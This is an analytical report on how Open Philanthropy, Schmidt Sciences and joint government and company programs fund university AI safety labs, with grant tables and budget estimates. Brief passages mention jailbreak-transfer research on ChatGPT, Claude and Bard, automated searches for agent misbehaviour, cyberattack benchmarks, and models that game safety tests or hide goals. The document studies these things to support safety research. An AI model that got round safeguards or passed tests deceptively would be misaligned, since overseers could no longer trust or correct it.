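Open Philanthropy starred eight of the areas as favorites, four of them in the adversarial group. It put a dagger on three areas where staff would set a high bar: designing new kinds of language models that are easier to understand, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. Staff told applicants weighing several topics to avoid the daggered areas and, ideally, pick a starred one.

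The last of those daggers is surprising because Open Philanthropy discouraged all but the strongest proposals for new approaches, even though it said there was an important possibility that no current approach would work for such systems. It gave no reason, but it may have found speculative work hard to judge or received too much of it in the past. The warning was also easy to miss, because Open Philanthropy's shorter announcement on the EA Forum starred only six areas and marked none as discouraged.

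Interpretability had grown from one direction in 2021 to a third of the new list. Truthfulness no longer had its own heading. Human feedback remained mainly in the question of whether models learn to trick the people who rate them. A lab that had planned around the 2021 directions would have found the new list familiar but would probably have had to reframe some of its work.

| | 2021 call | 2025 technical safety call |
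|---|---|---|
| Topics | Four directions | 21 areas; eight favored, three discouraged |
| Planned total | Not stated | About $40 million over five months |
| Size of each grant | Up to $1 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| Length | Up to two years | Typically six months to two years for a project |
| Renewal | None, but possible invitation to apply for more | Not stated |
| What it could pay for | Individual projects | Research expenses, projects, start-up packages, existing and new research organizations |
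| First application | Two to five pages and a budget | 300-word EOI |
| First answer | About six weeks after the deadline | Within two weeks of the EOI |
| Final decision | About eleven weeks after the deadline | About two months after the full proposal |
| Link to catastrophic risk | Required from every applicant | Staff might ask for it |
| Progress reports | Every six months, plus a final report | Not stated |

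The newer terms suit a university lab better in most respects. The larger maximum can cover students as well as computing, and a professor risks an hour on an expression of interest instead of several days on a proposal. A new kind of award, the start-up package, could even pay for a lab that did not exist yet.

### From an EOI to a funded lab

Open Philanthropy offered to add to the start-up packages of new professors, and made the same offer to people still looking for a faculty job. Universities usually offer these packages to pay for students and computing before a new professor has any federal grants, but the money may not go far in a field where experiments on large models are expensive.

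She might hear of the call from a colleague. Narayanan (2025), for example, forwarded it to an engineering mailing list at Auburn University on March 10, 2025. She most wants to design a new kind of language model whose reasoning is easy to follow. The list has a dagger beside that topic and a star beside a neighboring one, which is using existing knowledge of models' internals for practical tasks such as steering their behavior. The call set no limit on EOIs, so she could submit one for each topic, but she is also planning a lab and writes only the one for the starred topic.

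A new professor who submits her 300 words on March 20 will have an answer by April 3 if staff keep to their schedule. Open Philanthropy then invites her to send her research plans, timeline and budget, preferably within six weeks. Many applicants made avoidable mistakes at this stage. Nadeau, a grantmaker on the technical safety team, listed some common ones: ignoring the eligibility rules, showing a poor grasp of earlier work, failing to explain what is new, and having nobody on the team with experience of machine learning projects. A new professor should be able to avoid the last of these. She also has to choose the right form, because the one for research expenses doesn't cover stipends.

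If an applicant asks for $600,000 in direct costs, her university may add no more than $60,000 for overhead. If the university objects to that rate but waives overhead on gifts, Open Philanthropy may be able to pay through the university's gift office instead. Open Philanthropy staff talk to the applicant by video, and for a larger request they would want to discuss their main doubts further. They may ask how her work relates to the risks that concern them and encourage her to change the plan.

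She submits the full proposal in mid-May and, if all goes well, learns in mid-July that she has the grant, about four months after the process began. The organization still has to complete its legal checks before paying, but she can start recruiting with some confidence that the money will come.

The award could keep shaping her lab after it ends. Her first students will choose dissertation topics that fit the grant, and their papers will help determine what she can plausibly propose next. She may also build her reputation on the donor's favorite topic, which an established professor with five other grants could treat as a sideline. This influence gives donors a good reason to offer start-up packages, but it also makes them the award most exposed to mistakes in the list of topics.

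Open Philanthropy told candidates to apply even if they might take a job in industry instead, accepting that some applications would be wasted. It did not give a separate size or length for start-up packages, so a candidate comparing job offers could not tell from the call alone how many years of support to count on.

### What Open Philanthropy learned about demand

Open Philanthropy issued the 2025 call partly to find out how many researchers wanted money for AI safety. It called this partly an experiment and asked people to keep "a low bar" for sending in an expression of interest (EOI). It does not appear to have published the number of EOIs it received, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate. The number would be hard to interpret anyway, since a 300-word EOI takes very little effort to write.

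The call drew more interest than staff could handle. After the April deadline, they kept the form open until July for people they had asked to revise their expressions of interest, and they considered full proposals into September. That autumn, Coefficient Giving's hiring notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025) described substantial interest from researchers throughout the year. The team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, it hoped to reopen the call and perhaps leave it open permanently.

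Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that in early 2025 his colleagues saw that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier to do. In his account, progress now depended less on finding useful lines of research and more on money and talent. The technical team gave almost four times as much that year as the $40 million planned for the call, although the total includes support for nonprofits and other grants made outside the call. The increase suggests that good proposals existed, at least by the team's own standard.

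The calls also showed that funding many labs takes a lot of staff time, because somebody has to read the applications. Even if all three grantmakers had worked there for the whole of 2025, the year's 200-odd grants would have averaged more than 65 each, in addition to the proposals they rejected. Open Philanthropy made a single decision when it renewed CHAI's funding, initially for about $11.4 million. Spending the same amount in awards of the average size in 2022 would have taken about 16 grants. Keeping EOIs so short saved applicants time but gave staff more work.

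A staff member made the same point about the whole field in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimating that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post was a job advertisement, which gave the staff member reason to stress the value of the role. Still, the organization has acted as if it believes the claim. It changed its approval process for the 2025 call so that staff could act faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

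Coefficient Giving has also begun making much larger grants. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times the planned budget of the entire 2025 call. Such grants are understandably attractive to a short-staffed team because they move far more money per hour of work. Professors' small grants now compete with them for grantmakers' attention.

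### Who sets a lab's agenda?

The distributed-lab model can lose its advantage in variety of ideas when one donor supplies much of the money and publishes a list of topics. People disagree about how far this has happened.

Coefficient Giving's staff are open about their influence. In the hiring notice, the organization told candidates that grantmakers were "setting incentives for the entire field" and that it would often rely on their personal views of entire research agendas. Jake Mendel, a member of the technical safety team, explained in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals. He did this by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people, and steering applicants toward better-targeted or more ambitious projects.

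In one example Mendel gave, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something larger, and they later founded Theorem, a company working on mathematical proofs that software is correct. Both told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Mendel considers it a success, and a funder who suggests a hundredfold increase has an unusual amount of influence. But he chose the example to recruit colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how often his advice works out.

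In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) put the technical team's spending on agent benchmarks, the topic of the 2023 call, at roughly $25 million. If all of that counts toward the $46 million he later reported for technical safety in 2024, more than half of that year's technical safety giving went to a topic that a handful of staff had picked.

Critics disagree about whether the funder steers too much or too little. One researcher who had three calls with Coefficient Giving commented on Mendel's post that they thought most of its grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The researcher added that conversations with grantmakers are a poor way to correct a mistaken view, because most people who talk to them want money. The researcher proposed regranting, in which the funder gives money to experienced researchers who choose the final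 recipients. This would bring in other opinions, though they would also be biased toward whatever the chosen researchers considered the hard parts.

In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, the pseudonymous defun (2024) made nearly the opposite complaint, that at least two grants from the 2023 call had gone to professors who were building AI agents. One of them, for a little over $1 million, went to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark. In defun's view, Open Philanthropy was helping labs with their existing agendas and speeding up the technology it worried about.

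Open Philanthropy had anticipated this risk. When the 2023 calls opened, Cotra described a survey on the subject in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Ajeya, 2023), and staff decided that the benefits outweighed the danger. They excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents but accepted that a benchmark project might also improve agents. The rule applied to the project and did not restrict the professor's other work, so it could not fully address defun's complaint. A funder could do that only by controlling more of what grantees do, which would make the commenter's problem worse.

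Neither critic is a professor describing pressure from a grantmaker. That is only weak evidence that the pressure is mild, because a professor who hopes for another grant has little reason to complain in public.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the 2025 call that its 21 research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. It expected to fund some research outside them. A professor's chances of funding in 2025 therefore depended partly on whom Open Philanthropy had hired the year before. Another of its grantmakers, replying to Mendel's post, wrote that if Mendel had not joined, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the grantmaker knew those subjects less well.

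Berger warned of this danger in his letter of March 2026, describing a funder that thinks it has all the answers and fits grantees into its own plan "almost like subcontractors". He valued the organization's older habit of funding any opportunity that is cost-effective enough, because it leaves more room for what grantees know and the funder doesn't. But he also wanted to shift attention toward more ambitious goals, with staff taking responsibility for big problems, and said the right balance would vary by area. The warning is sincere enough, but it doesn't commit the organization to anything. A few months earlier, the organization had told job candidates that with more staff it could suggest changes to its largest grantees' research.

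The organization now serves more donors, but this doesn't help much either. Berger argued in 2025 that it was "increasingly incorrect" to see Open Philanthropy as a single funder making decisions from the top down. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and about a fifth in 2025. But Berger was discussing how these donors' preferences affect the division of money among causes such as global health and AI, which can change without the technical safety team choosing its topics differently.

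Such a call is meant to have some influence on what researchers study. If every professor kept studying the same things as before, Open Philanthropy would be paying for work it could have had for free. Mendel's colleague believed that many of the researchers he funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If that is right, the calls had a large counterfactual effect because they changed researchers' agendas. Economists have measured how much targeted calls usually change what scientists study in other fields.

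A donor should worry that the list might be wrong, because the same error would spread to many labs at once. CHAI has a version of this problem because it depends on Russell's judgment, and dividing the money among separate labs doesn't remove the problem if the same three grantmakers choose all of them. A center's students may not be able to apply to another funder, but a professor who thinks the donor is mistaken can, if another funder exists and has a different list.

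## Schmidt Sciences' programs and the jointly funded ones

Schmidt Sciences is another possible funder for professors who think Open Philanthropy has chosen the wrong topics. Open Philanthropy's staff came to AI safety because they feared a catastrophe. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund many kinds of science, from astrophysics to climate research, and expect AI to do a great deal of good. In November 2025 Eric Schmidt called AI "underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity". He also accepts that AI systems might act against human interests, and his organization presents safety research largely as a way to make AI trustworthy enough to use widely.

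### Fellowships that back a person

AI2050, the Schmidts' fellowship program, began in 2022. Its name comes from the question of what could make AI hugely beneficial by 2050. According to Schmidt Sciences, the couple committed $125 million to the program over five years, and Eric Schmidt chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Fellows work on a list of hard problems that includes making AI safe and reliable, but also using it to meet scientific and social challenges.

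Schmidt Sciences selects fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply. It chooses senior fellows for their past contributions to the field (Schmidt Sciences, 2024), while early career fellows are postdocs or professors without tenure. The senior awards have been much larger. In 2023 Schmidt Futures, an earlier Schmidt philanthropy, set aside up to $7 million for seven senior fellows, an average of up to $1 million each. That year's early career fellows could receive up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Sciences.

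The fellowships have since grown from two years of funding to three, starting with the 2025 group (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports the same length for the 2026 group, but slightly less money.

| Year | Senior fellows | Early career fellows | Total funding | Length | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
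| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million | Two years | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18 million | Three years | $214,000 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million | Three years | $190,000 |

The third year helps a professor who has promised a student several years of support. But the 2026 average would pay for fewer than two students at the per-student cost of Liang's 2017 grant. If senior fellows still receive more, most early career fellows get less than that average.

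Only some of this money supports AI safety, so counting the whole $125 million would greatly overstate the Schmidts' spending on it. Among the senior fellows of 2024, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had the clearest safety project. He is looking for ways to put an upper bound on the probability of harmful behavior so rare that it may never appear in testing. David Autor, an MIT economist in the same group, studies how AI will affect jobs and incomes. Of the three Carnegie Mellon fellows of 2026, Andrea Bajcsy is working on safer robots and Daniel Fried on ways for AI agents to check one another's commitments, while Akari Asai is trying to make agents more useful for scientific discovery.

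Funding a person is most useful early in a career. Three of the 2025 early career fellows were about to become assistant professors, at Harvard, NYU and MIT, so the award could serve them much like a start-up package. Fellowships can also go to people who have left the university, such as Adam Gleave, the former CHAI student, who became a fellow that year as head of the nonprofit FAR AI.

Despite their name, the fellowships somewhat resemble project grants. Schmidt Sciences announces a research plan with each senior fellow's name, and it also considers applicants' expertise and commitment when it funds projects. The bigger difference is that a little-known researcher with a good idea can answer a public call for projects but needs a nomination for AI2050. Because senior fellows are chosen for past work, and people with such records usually have other support, it is also doubtful how much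 research the fellowships add.

Schmidt Sciences also gives its fellows a few of the benefits of a center. They meet once a year and can apply for extra money for collaborations or computing. By November 2025 the program had 99 fellows at 42 institutions, who had started 17 collaborations, including a workshop on AI for drug discovery. That is a modest number for four years, and meeting once a year can't replace the daily contact that students have at CHAI.

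### Twenty-seven projects on language models

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced the first grants from its AI Safety Science program, which divided $10 million among 27 projects. The average grant, about $370,000, was little more than half the average award from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. The projects were meant to produce practical methods for testing large language models, so that the models would be less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Schmidt Sciences also promised computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models, because university researchers often lack both (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025).

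The recipients held quite different views of AI, so Schmidt Sciences evidently didn't require them to agree about catastrophic risk. They included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec, who is trying to develop AI that is safe by design, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. Some of the projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* concern the reliability of test scores. In one, researchers look inside a model for signs that it saw the test questions during training.

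Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon planned to use the Schmidt money to study adversarial transfer, or why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Transfer lets an attacker who can't look inside a company's model develop an attack on a different model and then try it on the company's. In 2023, Kolter had helped show that people could get around the safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. If attacks transfer because of something most models share, such as similar training data, fixing each model separately may not be enough.

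The grant probably didn't bring Kolter into the field. He had already worked on the security of AI systems for years, with $330,000 from Open Philanthropy for part of that time, and he headed his university's machine learning department. But the grant may have let him study the cause of a problem instead of demonstrating another attack.

Two professors at the University of Illinois used their grants to test AI agents. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, describes Kang's project as a set of benchmarks that measure how well agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Such research is expensive even after the tasks exist because the lab has to run the agents many times, so free access to a company's models can be worth a good deal. Open Philanthropy had already funded work of this kind through its 2023 call, so Schmidt Sciences expanded an existing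 line of research.

Li planned a virtual environment in which software automatically searches for ways to make AI systems and agents misbehave. She also wanted to find out how much access to a model testers need for different kinds of evaluation. A tester who can only send a model questions may miss problems that would show up in its internal activity. The answer would help governments and outside evaluators decide what access to request from companies.

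If the three awards were average-sized, each would pay for about three years of one student's work, at the rate in Liang's grant, or one year of a small team's work. That could fund a few papers or a working benchmark, but not a new lab.

### The 2026 call for larger projects

Schmidt Sciences became much more ambitious with its Science of Trustworthy AI call, which closed on May 17, 2026. The call offered two tiers of funding, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in second-tier proposals that could change what researchers think is possible. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy, because companies add data and computing power and hope that the result will behave well.

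It wanted work toward three aims. The first was to explain why models that do well in training can still pursue the wrong goal later. For example, a model might learn to seek users' approval instead of being helpful, or to pass safety tests instead of being safe. The difference may not appear until the model faces an unfamiliar situation.

The second aim was to develop better tests, as well as training methods that change what a model has learned and not just what it says. Schmidt Sciences said it was unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a good argument that the results would be valid. In Kang's case, this would mean showing that a high score reflected skill at cyberattacks rather than memory of published solutions, and that it predicted what an agent could do outside the laboratory.

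For the third aim, Schmidt Sciences asked how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. One proposal is to have two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Another is to divide a hard problem into parts that people can check. Most of this work had been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wanted experiments to show when such methods fail. Schmidt Sciences also included dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, which Open Philanthropy's 2025 list didn't place in a separate group.

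The two donors' interests had moved closer together. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences described its program mainly as testing language models, but a year later its questions covered deception, hidden goals and AI with superhuman abilities. It wanted applicants to argue plausibly that their work would meaningfully reduce risks from advanced AI, much as Open Philanthropy had in 2021. It did not mark favorite topics, though, and it welcomed proposals that didn't exactly match any of its questions.

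The terms also brought the distributed-lab model closer to a flagship center. Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several principal investigators and labs, and considered grouping supervision projects together. In the larger tier, it gave priority to work that was a main focus for the lead investigators, which would probably have ruled out an arrangement like Liang's, which took a fifth of his research time. An award of $5 million over three years provides about $1.7 million a year, more than the annual amount of Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI. It could support a group of professors on a shared problem without requiring a university to create a permanent center. But the group might break up when the money ran out, and under Schmidt Sciences' usual terms, even second-year funding depends on progress.

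Schmidt Sciences offered some resources that a single lab struggles to provide. Applicants could ask for money for computing or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Credits for companies' models and help from software engineers were also available.

Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers were due to decide in the summer of 2026. In mid-November the news on its home page included the latest AI2050 fellows and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no awards from this call. The organization may have made awards and told applicants without yet announcing them. Until it names the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether the preference for collaboration changed who received the money.

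Schmidt Sciences also ran a smaller pilot on interpretability, with a deadline later in May. According to Tel Aviv University's research office, it offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect deception by language models and steer them toward the truth. Open Philanthropy had dropped truthfulness as a separate heading the year before, so labs that had specialized in it could now apply to Schmidt Sciences instead.

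### Programs shared with governments and companies

Open Philanthropy helped fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation (NSF) program. NSF awarded $10.9 million for AI systems with precise safety limits that engineers have tested rigorously, for use in areas such as health care and transportation. One recipient was at the University of Wisconsin. The program's focus is closer to traditional safety engineering than to Beckstead and Bergal's worry about machines that seek power. A donor that works with a government agency may have to accept a broader definition of safety than its own.

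In July 2025, Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, a larger effort led by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. Other partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences (2025) said the partners planned to provide up to $20 million, with grants of up to $1.3 million each and computing support.

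UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total. The average grant would have been about $330,000 if the partners had stayed within the original $20 million, but they were still looking for supporters when they announced the $20 million.

In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences co-funded another call for research, on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the other partners as Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. The partners offered up to $10 million in total. Researchers could request up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched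 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

AI companies have a more direct role in the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it as founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Schmidt Sciences was one of several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Forum then took over and decided to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

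### What joint funding changes

Joint programs can draw on more reviewers than a donor's small team can provide. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI first assessed every application for qualities such as relevance, feasibility and originality. Its staff then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. This process limits the influence of one person's taste more than Coefficient Giving's does, where two people can usually approve a grant. UK AISI's staff still had a lot of influence, because the outside experts saw only proposals that the staff had selected and helped revise.

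Using a government agency's peer review can also leave less of a donor's money for research if the government's higher indirect-cost rates apply. At a 50% rate, before caps and exclusions, $10.9 million would pay for about $7.3 million of research, compared with $9.9 million under Open Philanthropy's 10% limit. An agency may still be worth the extra cost if its reviewers find good researchers whom the donor's staff would have missed.

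The Alignment Project reached well beyond computer science departments, with successful projects in fields including economics and cognitive science. A government program might attract researchers who had never heard of Schmidt Sciences, such as mathematicians. The same process also funded people whom donors already knew. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, won support for his idea of a "Scientist AI" that is safe by design. Schmidt Sciences had already supported Bengio's safety research, and he was on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board guided overall strategy while other people assessed the proposals, so he may have had no part in the decision. But it is hard to keep advisers and applicants separate in a field this small. Kolter sat on the same board while holding a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

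Having several donors also doesn't guarantee a wider range of topics. The partners in the multi-agent call drew on a paper from Google DeepMind, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation and a program plan from ARIA. Applicants had to study agents controlled by different people or organizations, under realistic conditions. According to Schmidt Sciences, the call excluded work on the alignment or interpretability of a single system, and simple games without a credible way to extend the results to real agents. Both exclusions would have ruled out CHAI's off-switch game. Schmidt Sciences explained that other channels already covered some of the excluded subjects, which is reasonable as long as those channels remain available.

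A lab with a joint grant is less exposed to one donor's change of mind, but it may depend on the organization that manages the fund, as the closing of the Meridian Institute showed. When the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund, a body created by AI companies became responsible for grants to study the kind of systems they sell. A similar problem can arise without company money. Kang and Li's program came with access to OpenAI's models, and a lab that relies on a company for free access has some reason to avoid offending it.

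Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy also sometimes support the same professors. Jacob Steinhardt has been an AI2050 early career fellow and has received Open Philanthropy grants, and Kolter has received money from both organizations. Two cases can't show how common this is, but a second donor mainly helps professors who already have funding, rather than those neither organization has noticed.

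## What the grant records show about who was paid and how much

Open Philanthropy named the recipients of its first large round of university grants, made in April 2022, but did not publish how much each received. It has usually listed later awards individually, with a sum and a date. These records show the size of a typical grant, but the total that universities have received remains very uncertain.

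### The April 2022 round

Good Ventures groups the 24 recipients by the four research directions in the 2021 call, with one professor under "other".

| Research direction | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | David Bau (Northeastern), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
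| Enhancing human feedback | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (NYU), Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts, Amherst), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
| Truthful and honest AI | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (NYU), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina, Chapel Hill) |
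| Other | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

Stanford has three recipients, NYU has two, and the other 19 institutions have one each. Clark, who works at a nonprofit research institute, is the only recipient outside higher education. Fifteen of the 24 recipients had projects on human feedback or truthfulness, and only two had projects on measuring risks. Within two years, Open Philanthropy had reversed that emphasis and was spending most of its technical budget on tests of what AI systems can do.

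The list has changed at least twice. Open Philanthropy posted the earliest version of the notice on its website in 2022, with a total of $14,459,002 and also 24 names. Four were individuals with no institution: Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had raised the total to $15,700,072, removed those four and added Ganguli, Kang and Krueger. The May 2025 update added Belinkov and another $904,665.

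Open Philanthropy didn't explain these changes. The four professors' grants may have taken longer to arrange, or Open Philanthropy may have funded them later and filed the grants under the same heading. Some of the $16.6 million therefore probably reached labs well after April 2022.

Dividing the latest total among the 24 named recipients gives an average of about $692,000 each, or $346,000 a year if every grant ran for the two years that the call allowed. The true average could be lower but not higher, because the notice says only that the recipients "include" these people. If the total still covers the four individuals whose names no longer appear, the average falls to about $593,000. The call allowed up to $1 million per project, so some labs could have received several times as much as others.

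At least one recipient soon got more funding. Before the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. This looks like an early case of the follow-on funding that the call had offered as a possibility for outstanding work.

### What an average award buys

Grant notices rarely include a budget, so the budget below is estimated. It divides one year of the average award using two known rates: Open Philanthropy's cost per student for its 2019 fellowships and its 10% limit on indirect costs. The figures for the postdoc and for summer pay and travel are assumptions, and the remainder is allocated to computing.

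| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three doctoral students | $174,000 | $58,000 each, the 2019 fellowship rate |
| One postdoc | $90,000 | Assumed pay and benefits |
| Professor's summer pay, travel and publication | $20,000 | Assumed |
| Computing and access to models | $30,500 | Remainder |
| Indirect costs | $31,500 | 10% of the items above |
| Total | $346,000 | |

This budget is probably optimistic. Liang's 2017 grant cost nearly twice as much per student, and at that rate the award would pay for three students and nobody else. Without the overhead limit, a university charging 50% would leave the lab with about $84,000 less a year, which is nearly the full cost of the postdoc.

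The budget is tightest for computing. Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley received about $860,000 a year for computing in 2025, 28 times what this budget leaves. To spend even a tenth as much as Steinhardt's lab, the professor would have to give up a student. A lab with an average award could study small models or send questions to a company's model, but not train large ones. The free computing and model access offered with Schmidt Sciences' grants are therefore worth more to such a lab than they may appear.

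CHAI, the Berkeley center, received a renewal in 2021 that provides about $2.4 million a year, enough to fund seven average labs. On the budget above, those labs would have 21 doctoral students and seven postdocs, close to the roughly 30 students and postdocs that CHAI reported in the same period. The match is partly luck, because some of CHAI's students had fellowships or other grants and the center also paid for staff and workshops. Still, the records are not good evidence that either model was much cheaper per researcher.

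Separate labs were not obviously a cheaper way to involve professors either. CHAI's renewal provided about $266,000 a year for each of its nine faculty investigators, compared with $346,000 for each recipient in the 2022 round. But several of those nine worked at other universities and had large programs of their own, and the center did not split its grant equally among them. The main benefit of the extra money is that a professor with a separate grant controls the funds and can choose research directions without a center director's approval.

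The grants differ more in how long they last than in cost per person. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $17.7 million directly in awards meant to cover 2016 to 2026. It gave two dozen other recipients slightly less in total for two years, which is less than half the length of a typical doctorate.

### A fall before the rise

When those two-year grants ran out in 2024, there was less money to replace them. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's count from the public database, puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at $62.1 million in 2022, excluding evaluations and benchmarks. That total fell to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million counted for 2024, mostly because of the 2023 call for agent benchmarks.

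These numbers are rough. The count relies mainly on grant titles, treats field-building as part of technical safety, and comes with a warning about errors. The 2024 figure was a projection made before the year ended, and Coefficient Giving later reported $46 million for technical safety that year. But a few misclassified grants could not explain a decline of more than 80%. A professor whose interpretability grant ended in spring 2024 would have sought renewal at about the worst time since the first call.

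Technical safety giving recovered just as abruptly, rising from an unusually low year to $157 million in 2025. That was about two and a half times the outsider's figure for 2022, not counting evaluations. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025, so the average was at most about $785,000. Most of the growth therefore came from making more grants, and the average award was not much larger than in April 2022.

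These totals cover only technical research. Coefficient Giving also reports broader totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, which include security and field-building, such as courses and fellowships that bring people into AI safety. If it counted both pairs in the same way, technical research made up about 27% of the broader total in 2024 and 45% in 2025, so the broader totals would overstate research funding by a factor of more than two. Even the narrower totals may include research done outside universities.

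### How much went to universities?

Neither pair of totals separates universities from other recipients, so an estimate has to start from individual awards. Two lists of grants filed under AI risk are long enough to use. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* has ten awards from July to October 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* has 25 from roughly December 2024 to May 2025. The second list leaves out the amount of one award, to the University of Texas at Austin, but Good Ventures' *Grants Database* gives it as $1,650,000.

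The calculation below counts an award as university funding if a university or its fundraising arm received it. It then separates technical safety research, including benchmarks, from work on AI policy and economics.

| | July–October 2024 | About December 2024–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 10 | 25 |
| Total | $11.1 million | $29.6 million |
| Paid to universities | $4.5 million (40%) | $13.0 million (44%) |
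| Paid to universities for technical safety | $4.5 million (40%) | $4.0 million (14%) |

Universities received a similar share in both periods, but for different purposes. In the later period, more than two-thirds of their money came from two awards, $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for MIT's research on AI trends and impacts. Neither award funded the kind of lab that the 2021 call was aimed at.

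Universities' share of the money also depends on which other grants are counted. Without the two policy organizations on the 2024 list, it rises from 40% to 84%. On the later list, university labs received between two-fifths and two-thirds of the technical funding, depending mainly on whether general support for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, counts as technical safety.

A search for recipients with "university" in their names would miss some of this money. The database lists Daniel Kang, not the University of Illinois, as the recipient of $680,000 for research on benchmarks. A $517,693 award for a data science benchmark went to Cambridge in America, which raises money for the University of Cambridge. The later list also includes $59,400 that a nonprofit received on behalf of a Berkeley lab. Counting that sum and Kang's award raises the share for technical work at universities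 in the later period from 14% to 16%.

About 40 to 45% is therefore a reasonable figure for the university share in these two periods, but not for all of 2024 or 2025. The lists cover only 35 awards, omit some AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy files under global catastrophic risks, and end before most of the money from the 2025 call is likely to have gone out. For 2022, the April round alone equaled about a quarter of the $62.1 million in the outsider's count, so the university share was probably at least close to that. There is no basis yet for a 2026 estimate.

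### Where the university money went

The records show more about how concentrated the funding was, although again only for part of the period. Between July 2024 and May 2025, nine universities received 14 awards worth $12.8 million in total. This count combines the technical awards on the two lists with three more from the database, and counts Kang's award under Illinois.

| University | Awards | Amount | Share |
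|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 4 | $4.2 million | 33% |
| Texas at Austin | 2 | $2.5 million | 20% |
| Maryland | 1 | $1.7 million | 13% |
| Illinois | 2 | $1.3 million | 10% |
| Princeton | 1 | $0.9 million | 7% |
| Oxford | 1 | $0.6 million | 5% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | $0.6 million | 5% |
| Cambridge | 1 | $0.5 million | 4% |
| Michigan State | 1 | $0.5 million | 4% |

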